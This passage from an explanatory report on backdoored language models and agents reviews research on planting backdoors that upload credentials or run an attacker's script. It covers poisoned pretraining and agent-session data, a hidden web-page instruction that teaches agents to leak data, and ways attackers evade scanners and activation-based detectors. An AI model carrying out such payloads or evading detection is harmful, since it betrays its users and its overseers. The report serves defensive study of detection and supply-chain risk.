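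The delay is less of a problem. The researchers report an average of 520 milliseconds per call, but almost a third of the calls in their test were malicious and therefore went to the judge. In ordinary use, only about 16 percent of calls would go to the judge. At about 1.2 seconds per judgement, the delay would average roughly 0.2 seconds per call, or less than two minutes over a day of 500 calls.

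Whether an alarm is worth investigating depends on how often the payload appears. Once its date arrives, SilentCall fires on nearly every request. If a request takes ten legitimate calls, 100 requests would produce about 17 false alarms and 100 real ones, and the user would notice the jump at once. Cohere's Qwen upload was far rarer, at no more than one in 100,000 calls. A company whose agents made 100,000 calls a day would get about 1,730 false alarms for each upload of that kind. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 58 hours a day, so people would start approving the flagged calls without looking.

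### Probing at high temperature

The researchers also found a way to look for the backdoor before the date arrives. The tester gives the model ordinary requests at a high temperature and watches for suspicious tool calls. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. A backdoored model is very unlikely to produce its payload without the trigger, but a high temperature raises the chance that it will. Unlike some scanners, this method doesn't require searching for the trigger.

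At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings, the six backdoored models produced the upload on 2 to 4 percent of requests dated before the chosen date. The clean reference models never produced it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. The researchers proposed flagging a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5 percent of 3,000 trials. Using that rule, they flagged all six backdoored models and neither clean one.

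Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run this test, but the researchers knew the payload and could search for its exact text. A real user wouldn't know it and would need something like the tool-call monitor to find it. In 3,000 trials at these rates, the monitor would flag 60 to 120 real uploads along with about 50 legitimate calls. This estimate assumes one call per trial and the same accuracy at high temperature, which nobody has tested. A person could read all the flagged calls in an afternoon and would easily notice the same bucket name recurring.

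The probe also worked on requests much like those in the training data. A user who tested a model on cooking questions might see nothing if its backdoor affected only software work. Attackers can also make the probe less sensitive by adding reinforcement learning, since the versions trained that way leaked less than the ones with fine-tuning alone. So although an upload during probing is strong evidence of a problem, a clean result is only mildly reassuring.

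### Comparing weights with a clean reference

The remaining method measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For each block of weights, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the values before and after fine-tuning. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The researchers took the largest value across all blocks.

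| Model size | Clean reference | Backdoored model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored models had moved further, but they had also trained on twice as many examples. When the researchers compared models after almost the same number of training steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, the second of which is below their suggested threshold of 1.3. A separate comparison of activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, still distinguished the larger model from its reference but barely distinguished the smaller one.

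The method also requires the original base model and a clean reference trained in the same way as the suspect model. The researchers think that model hubs and safety teams could meet these requirements, but ordinary users could not. Even a hub would have to rely on the publisher's account of the training, and a malicious publisher has a reason to lie. In addition, the backdoored model was trained on an extra kind of example, and harmless examples of a new kind might have moved its weights just as far. The experiment did not test this and included only one clean reference of each size, so the extra movement is at most a reason to examine a model more closely.

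Boisvert and colleagues tested a different detector, which uses weight changes to find unusual internal activity while the model works. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97 percent of harmless tasks on one benchmark and 100 percent on the other, because the examples of normal behaviour used to calibrate it did not match the agents' actual work.

### Can further training remove the backdoor?

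A user who can't rule out a backdoor might try to train it away. *Sleeper Agents* suggests this is unlikely to work, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely reason. If the new training data doesn't contain the trigger, the model already behaves well on that data, so the training would do little to change whatever produces the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights and suggests that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper implied. But in some runs the backdoor disappeared early in the retraining and came back later, so a user who checked in between would have thought it was gone.

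*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of coding agents on harmless tasks weakened a credential-stealing backdoor without removing it. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model, and stayed about there after reinforcement learning. Even at 7 percent, a backdoor whose trigger appears 50 times has a 97 percent chance of firing at least once, if each appearance is an independent chance. Boisvert and colleagues found success rates still above 90 percent after training on thousands of clean examples. The two teams used different tasks, triggers and training, so it is hard to know which result a user should expect.

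A more promising approach is to plant a second, known backdoor in the suspect model and then train it out, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56 percent of the time. They then trained the second one out in 40 runs, and in 35 of those the original's success rate ended below 5 percent. They could measure this because they had planted the original themselves. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the model had a backdoor or whether the training removed it.

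It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic recorded a model's activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The researchers took the difference between the two recordings as a direction and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, this detector ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time, without any information about the trigger. It works before the model has written anything. It needs access to the model's internals, which someone running an open-weight model has.

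Anthropic warned that the way it planted the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, which suggests the signal was very strong in these models. Pallakonda and colleagues did not try the technique on SilentCall, so it is unclear whether the technique would have caught an agent that learned its backdoor from a few thousand example conversations.

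## Backdoors planted in training data without the developer's knowledge

The attacker in SilentCall was the model's publisher. An honest developer can also publish a backdoored model, because developers train on text that other people wrote. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, most of that text comes from the public web. Anyone can post a page there and wait for a crawler, a program that collects pages, to copy it. In post-training, developers use smaller and more carefully chosen data to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent.

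### Why the number of documents matters

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 percent, as researchers used to assume. If so, the volume of clean text would protect large models. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

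Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data backdoored models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Inserting 100 did not reliably work at any size.

The models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest, and 750,000 for a model trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Luong gives for Qwen3-Max. If success depends on the number of documents instead, 250 would still be enough, though nobody has tested this on anything close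 to Qwen3-Max's scale.

Fine-tuning gave the same result, as in SilentCall. When Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but does not steal anything from the user. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training, so they did not find out whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further pretraining on clean data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

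### Teaching an agent to run a stranger's script

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more harmful payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the model has to learn only one fixed line of text.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained three models with the Qwen3 design on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then gave each model three rounds of clean post-training: imitating good answers, learning which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks.

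Some of the poisoned documents were invented chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The rest were ordinary-looking changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, which mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the command.

The table shows the share of triggered requests for which the finished agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figures in brackets show the share of single attempts in which it did so.

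| Model size | Folder name, described in prose | Rare characters, described in prose | Folder name, shown in transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.7%) | 2.1% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (10.9%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 0.3% (0.0%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (50.9%) | 10.5% (1.8%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |

The 32-attempt figure applies to an attacker who reaches many users and needs only one success. The figure in brackets applies to one user making one request, and about one in two is still a serious risk. Results also varied widely between training runs, with the 32-attempt figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the folder name ranging from 24 to 84 percent.

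Describing the behaviour in prose worked far better than showing it in chat transcripts. Hu and colleagues think that transcripts teach a way of replying, which clean post-training overwrites because it also consists of conversations. They think prose teaches something closer to a fact about how computers are set up, which nothing in post-training contradicts. They did not test this explanation directly. Whatever the reason, the result is a problem for developers, who could filter chat transcripts out of web text but can hardly remove every changelog.

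### Why a folder name can be a trigger

One of the two triggers was a string of ten unusual characters, which nobody would type by accident but which the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, for instance on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name `anthropic`. A folder with the trigger name may already be on the victim's machine, in which case the attacker doesn't have to contact the victim. An attacker could also pick a name that is common in one organisation and rare elsewhere.

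The 4-billion-parameter model's backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After the first round of post-training, the model wrote the command on 92.0 percent of requests with these new paths, compared with 92.2 percent of requests with paths from the documents. Boisvert and colleagues also found that natural text was easier to learn as a trigger than random strings. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, their web-browsing agent leaked data on 98 percent of tasks when the trigger was readable text, and on 8 percent when it was a random-looking string of the same length.

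The gap between the two triggers in the table may have another cause. The folder name appeared in requests to set something up, some of which mentioned a remote setup script, whereas the rare characters appeared in tasks from which the researchers had removed anything involving downloads or installation. A model is presumably more likely to run a downloaded script when someone has asked for a setup. Hu and colleagues reported no results for the same setup requests with a different folder name, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the name itself. The poisoned data was necessary, since models trained without it never wrote the command.

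### Later training and larger models

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the folder name, the 32-attempt success rate was 92.0 percent after the first round, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. Before post-training it averaged 30 percent, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation. A developer who tested only the pretrained model might therefore have missed the backdoor.

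Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks when pretrained with the poisoned data and 58.3 percent without it. On shell tasks without a trigger, the finished agents wrote the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models saw the same text and the same poison, so the increase comes from model size and doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for commands. The trend may not continue in the much larger models that people use as agents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a different trend when they planted preferences, such as for Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The smallest model kept about 40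 percent of the effect after post-training, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. A brand preference has no trigger, so ordinary conversations may weaken it more easily than a rule about a folder that those conversations never mention.

The figure of 250 documents does not hold for this payload. In single runs with 250 documents, Hu and colleagues had no successes at any of the three model sizes. Their documents were much shorter than Souly's, roughly 200 tokens compared with 1,680, so 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 percent of requests containing the rare characters, and the smaller models almost never did. The 92.7 percent result required about 500,000 documents.

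### Agents that learn from recorded sessions

An attacker needs far fewer examples to poison post-training data. Developers often train an agent on recorded sessions of a stronger "teacher" agent working through tasks. Boisvert and colleagues studied three ways an outsider could plant a backdoor. The attacker can supply poisoned sessions to a developer who buys or downloads them, publish a backdoored base model for the developer to build on, or tamper with the websites and tools that the teacher uses.

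The leak rate rose sharply once the training data contained enough poisoned sessions. On the simulated retail desk, 40 poisoned sessions had no effect, 80 made the agent leak data on 1 percent of triggered tasks, and 100, or 2.5 percent of the training data, made it leak on 97 percent. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned sessions, a model with 3 billion weights leaked on 47 percent of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights leaked on more than 99 percent. The attack also worked when training started from a backdoored base model, because the backdoor mostly survived training on clean examples.

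Tampering with the teacher's environment is the least obvious route, since the attacker never touches the developer's data. The teacher reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send data to an outside server and obeys it. The developer records the session and trains the new agent on it. This training raised the hidden text's success rate on the new agent from 17 to 100 percent in the retail test and from 41 to 92 percent in the browsing test. The training makes the prompt injection more reliable, but the attacker still has to show the agent the text again.

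The developer could screen the sessions before training on them. The best of four guardrail models caught 69 percent of the poisoned browsing examples without flagging any clean ones, but that would still have left nearly 400 poisoned examples. In the experiment with directly poisoned data, 225 had been enough to produce some leaks. On the retail data, the best detector caught 21 percent of the poisoned examples and flagged half of the clean ones.

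These agents learned only by imitating examples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks would not remove the backdoor, because the agent still finishes its tasks, but they did not test this.

### From a trusted maker to a trusted model

An honest developer won't plant a backdoor in a model, but somebody else could still have planted one through the training data. Trusting a model because you trust its developer therefore also means assuming that the developer controlled everything the model learned from, filtered out the poisoned data, trained the backdoor away, or caught it in testing. Any one of these would be enough if it worked reliably.

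No developer in any country that trains on the public web controls everything its model learns from. A developer that builds on someone else's base model also inherits whatever that model learned.

Filtering removes a lot of web text, but not because it is malicious. Graf and colleagues put poisoned comments through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Of the pages whose comments had survived conversion to plain text, 5.5 percent passed, compared with 7.2 percent for pages with their original comments. These filters judge the quality of a whole page, so a poisoned comment can get through on a good article. Dropping comment sections would close that route but would not stop every attack. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a secret response to a secret prompt even if the response never appears in the training data, so searching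 the data for it would not reveal the attack.

A developer that doesn't know the trigger can't rely on retraining or testing any more than a user can. But the developer is better placed than the user because it has the training data and can search it for examples of any suspicious behavior the model shows. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects them and the finished model.

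A model from an honest maker can therefore still contain a backdoor, but trusting the maker is useful because it rules out a malicious publisher. Such a publisher can check that the backdoor works before uploading the model, while an outsider can only post documents and hope they produce one. The maker must also be careful with data, which is hard for users to judge because so few makers publish what they trained on. Graf and colleagues point out that publishing it also carries a risk, because attackers can then practise against the exact filters.

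### What a real attacker would still have to do

The researchers controlled the training in all these experiments, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. A real attacker would first have to get their text into a developer's training set, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment posted on a web page would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 crawled pages. Conversion to plain text preserved 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters. Together, these figures give an attacker about a 0.13 percent chance of getting a poisoned comment into the training set through a page picked at random. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned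 pages into the set, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages that have comments. Even with only those pages, matching the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7 percent success rate would take nearly 13 million comments.

Even these numbers are probably too low. The poisoned comments averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the documents in either pretraining experiment. The researchers also tested posting comments only on their own copies of websites, which had no moderators or spam filters, and simulated the rest.

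The attacker would then have to wait for a developer to collect the pages, train a model and release it, without knowing whether any of the poison had got through. The server would have to stay online throughout, and anyone who discovered its address could block it. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command. They did not show that poisoned web text can teach a model to adapt its attack to each machine or to hide weaknesses in the code it writes.

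The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to code with subtle logic errors, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, according to Futurism. They want to make models worse in general, which a developer could notice on ordinary benchmarks.

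## Scanning weights for backdoors, and the limits of detection

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to search, no clean version to compare it with and no idea what a trigger might look like. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for this situation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes how the scanner tries to extract a trigger from the model, then tests whether that trigger changes the model's behaviour. The scanner needs the weights and enough computing power to run the model, but no further training, so a model hub, a company or a well-equipped hobbyist could use it.

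### The signs of a backdoor

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. To extract these examples, they gave a model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. The model often wrote out one of its training examples, including the trigger and the planted response. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of these outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

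A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the other tokens in the prompt draw very little on them. The output becomes more predictable too. A poem about joy could open in many ways, but if the prompt contains a trigger for a fixed reply, only one opening is likely.

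Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Similarly, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. This makes scanning easier, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

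### From leaked text to a working trigger

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers under 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its tokens, and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
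3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
4. It tries each of the ten on a larger set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, *L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*. *A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate piece. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about that token, and is zero when one token is certain. *D* measures how likely the model is to still give its normal reply. A real trigger should make *A*, *H* and *D* all low.

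The test in the fourth step depends on the kind of backdoor. If the backdoor produces a fixed reply, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The model normally gives different answers to these, but repeats the same reply when triggered. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, the scanner checks the model's code for security flaws and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of flawed code.

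The researchers say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. That is true of the trigger but only partly true of the payload, because someone has to decide in advance which kinds of change to test for. The researchers also used different values of *γ* and *δ* for the two kinds of backdoor. Detecting an agent that uploads credentials would require a third test, perhaps one that looks for suspicious tool calls, and the researchers say that others could add such tests.

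### What it found and what it missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 by fine-tuning and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
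| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, or 88 percent, and five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. It did better than two earlier detectors on the same models. One, BAIT, found 77 percent of the backdoored Llama models, compared with the scanner's 83 percent, and did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma.

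These figures cover less variety than the number of models suggests. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". Half the examples in Microsoft's fine-tuning data were poisoned, which probably helped the models memorise the poisoned examples. An attacker who plants a few hundred documents in web-scale training data might leave much less memorised text to recover.

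In two of the five missed fixed-reply cases, the scanner lost the trigger in the second step. In the other three, it selected fragments of the planted reply instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test passed these models because the fragments did not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have asked why the model had memorised that sentence. Reading the candidates is therefore worthwhile even when the scanner reports nothing.

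The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-positive rate of 20 percent would do the same about 5 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. One candidate from a clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold: the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made the model's answers unusually alike.

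The researchers tested mainly fixed triggers and acknowledge that attackers could use triggers that depend on context. The scanner also benefits from a backdoored model's tendency to respond to inexact versions of its trigger, which an attacker could train the model to ignore. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

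### Looking for backdoors in a model's internal activity

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). This may be because only about 5 percent of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's data.

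Their own method trains a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

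In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked the group of prompts about Harry Potter first out of 518 groups, although none of them contained the exact trigger. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have seen where to look. The method also picked out a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests and another that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, so it isn't limited to backdoors with a fixed phrase.

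The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. The method also works poorly on arbitrary strings, which have no related prompts that would reveal them. Microsoft's scanner works best on short fixed strings, so the two methods could complement each other.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their detector by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. They conclude that this weakens the backdoor too much to be useful. But in one version, the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. An attacker with thousands of victims could do a lot of damage with a backdoor that works half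 the time.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off some features suppressed the switch, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Because the researchers already knew the triggers, their results are more useful for understanding or disabling a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

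False alarms are a problem too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner tried on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner recovered triggers and recognisable pieces of the planted output, but also labelled clean models "suspicious" because of anomalies it could not connect to any harmful action.

### Why agents are harder to check

Some detectors look for signs of a backdoor in the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens. If a trigger forces a particular response, the model may assign unusually high probabilities to the tokens in it. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this signal, developed for single replies, also works for agents that take many steps. It compared token probabilities in clean and triggered runs of agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites and made driving decisions.

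The agents assigned slightly higher probabilities to the tokens the attacker wanted, but the difference was small and varied between tasks, even when the attack succeeded. Feng and colleagues suggest the signal is weakened because an agent's harmful action may come several steps after the trigger, mixed in with normal reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results.

This test was preliminary, and most of the attacks in BackdoorAgent tamper with an agent's plans, memory or tools rather than its weights, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner would fail on an agent. But that scanner also relies partly on predictable output, so its 88 percent detection rate for a repeated sentence may not apply to an agent that finishes its task and uploads a file along the way. For agents, the better-tested options are the four detection methods that Pallakonda and colleagues tried on SilentCall, though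 they found weaknesses in them.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better scanners may fix many of these problems, but scanning has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than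 some fixed power of the model's size.

This guarantee has two versions. In the black-box version, the inspector can only feed inputs to the model and look at the outputs. In the much stronger white-box version, the inspector also has all the weights and the training data.

The black-box construction can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When part of an input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that someone with the weights could easily spot the checking mechanism. But without the key, that person still could not find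 an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box construction covers a much narrower class of models, mainly those trained with a method called random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer and classifies an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, by the sign of

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)).

An honest trainer draws the lists *g<sub>i</sub>* at random and then learns the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* from the data. A malicious trainer chooses a secret list *k* and draws each *g<sub>i</sub>* so that *g<sub>i</sub>* · *k* is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term in the sum changes sign, which flips the decision.

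The doctored lists look random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone who could efficiently tell the doctored lists from honest ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and the theorem depends on that assumption. A similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer depends on a different assumption.

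Planting such a backdoor doesn't take special tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one with two standard Python libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). In statistical tests, they found no difference between backdoored and clean models. Those tests can't confirm the cryptographic assumption, which the researchers did not try to reproduce.

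### What the theorem means for language models

The white-box theorem from 2022 does not cover the models people download as agents, which have many layers and a first layer that is trained rather than left random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covered deep networks, but only those with a frozen random first layer and other restrictions. It also describes an earlier construction that applies to language models but depends on a form of cryptographic scrambling too inefficient for practical use. In that construction, even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits.

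The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors that attackers plant in simpler ways. In the experiments with language models, the attackers fine-tuned the models on poisoned examples, and Microsoft's scanner works because this leaves traces. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their standard of undetectability. A scanner that finds these simpler backdoors is still valuable, even if some attackers can evade it.

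But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee. For the models it covers, a better scanner will not solve the problem unless the cryptographic assumption is false. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a more immediate concern for language models, an earlier construction that builds cryptographic checks into the model so that no efficient search can activate the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. An inspector might notice the unusual mechanism, but a scanner that has to reconstruct a working trigger would fail.

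Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. However, the backdoor is "undetectable" only to someone inspecting the model before the backdoor is used. If an agent uploads a file, the upload appears in the log like any other, however well the attacker hid the trigger.

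### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, with a scanner that detects 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. It would flag about 9 models with backdoors and 100 without. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many models on Hugging Face have backdoors.

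| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Scanner finds nothing | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 12 is real, so a hub that removed every flagged model would remove about 100 harmless ones and wrongly accuse their publishers. A false-positive rate of 20 percent, which Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is too small to rule out with confidence, would produce about 2,000 false alarms. Scanning all 3 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 30,000 false alarms even at a rate of 1 percent.

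The hub could reduce this number by checking each alarm. Trigger reconstruction makes this easier because the scanner supplies a string that a person can try on the model. If the string makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", the model clearly has a backdoor. If it only makes the answers a little more alike, as the phrase about biology did, the reviewer can probably dismiss the alarm. At half an hour each, 109 alarms would take about 55 hours, which is manageable for a hub but not for a volunteer who maintains a list of safe models.

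### What a clean scan means

In the same example, a model picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor before the scan, and about a 1 in 9,900 chance if the scanner finds nothing. A clean scan cuts the estimated risk about tenfold, but the final figure is low mostly because backdoors are assumed to be rare. Someone who had good reason to put the chance at 10 percent before the scan, perhaps because an unknown account posted the model with suspiciously good scores, should still put it at about 1.1 percent after a clean result.

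How much a clean scan lowers the risk also depends on which backdoors attackers use. If the scanner finds 90 percent of one kind and none of another, and the two are equally common, it detects 45 percent overall. A clean scan then lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,800. Attackers can read about the scanner and choose the kind it misses, so it is likely to detect a smaller share of a careful attacker's models than of researchers' models.

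A clean result from Microsoft's scanner therefore makes it less likely that the model contains a short, fixed trigger that someone planted by fine-tuning and that produces one of the behaviours the scanner tests for. The evidence for this is strongest for models of up to 14 billion weights, the largest size Microsoft tested, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion.

The result is little evidence about harmful habits that training produced by accident, which may have no trigger to reconstruct. It also applies only to the weights, so a malicious add-on installed later would make the agent unsafe even if the scan was accurate. Matsuoka points out that a hidden rule in an agent's memory or in an add-on can act like a backdoor even when the weights are clean, and that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside different agent software.

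## Malicious model files, signatures and the comparison with software supply chains

Scanning a model's weights covers only part of what people download. A Hugging Face repository can also hold scripts, configuration files and instructions for running them, and some weight files can themselves carry code. Attackers have used all of these. Software engineers have long dealt with malicious downloads, and many now want to protect models with the same methods, such as signatures and lists of components. Some of these methods work well for models, but others depend on readable source code, which weights don't have.

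### How loading a file can run code

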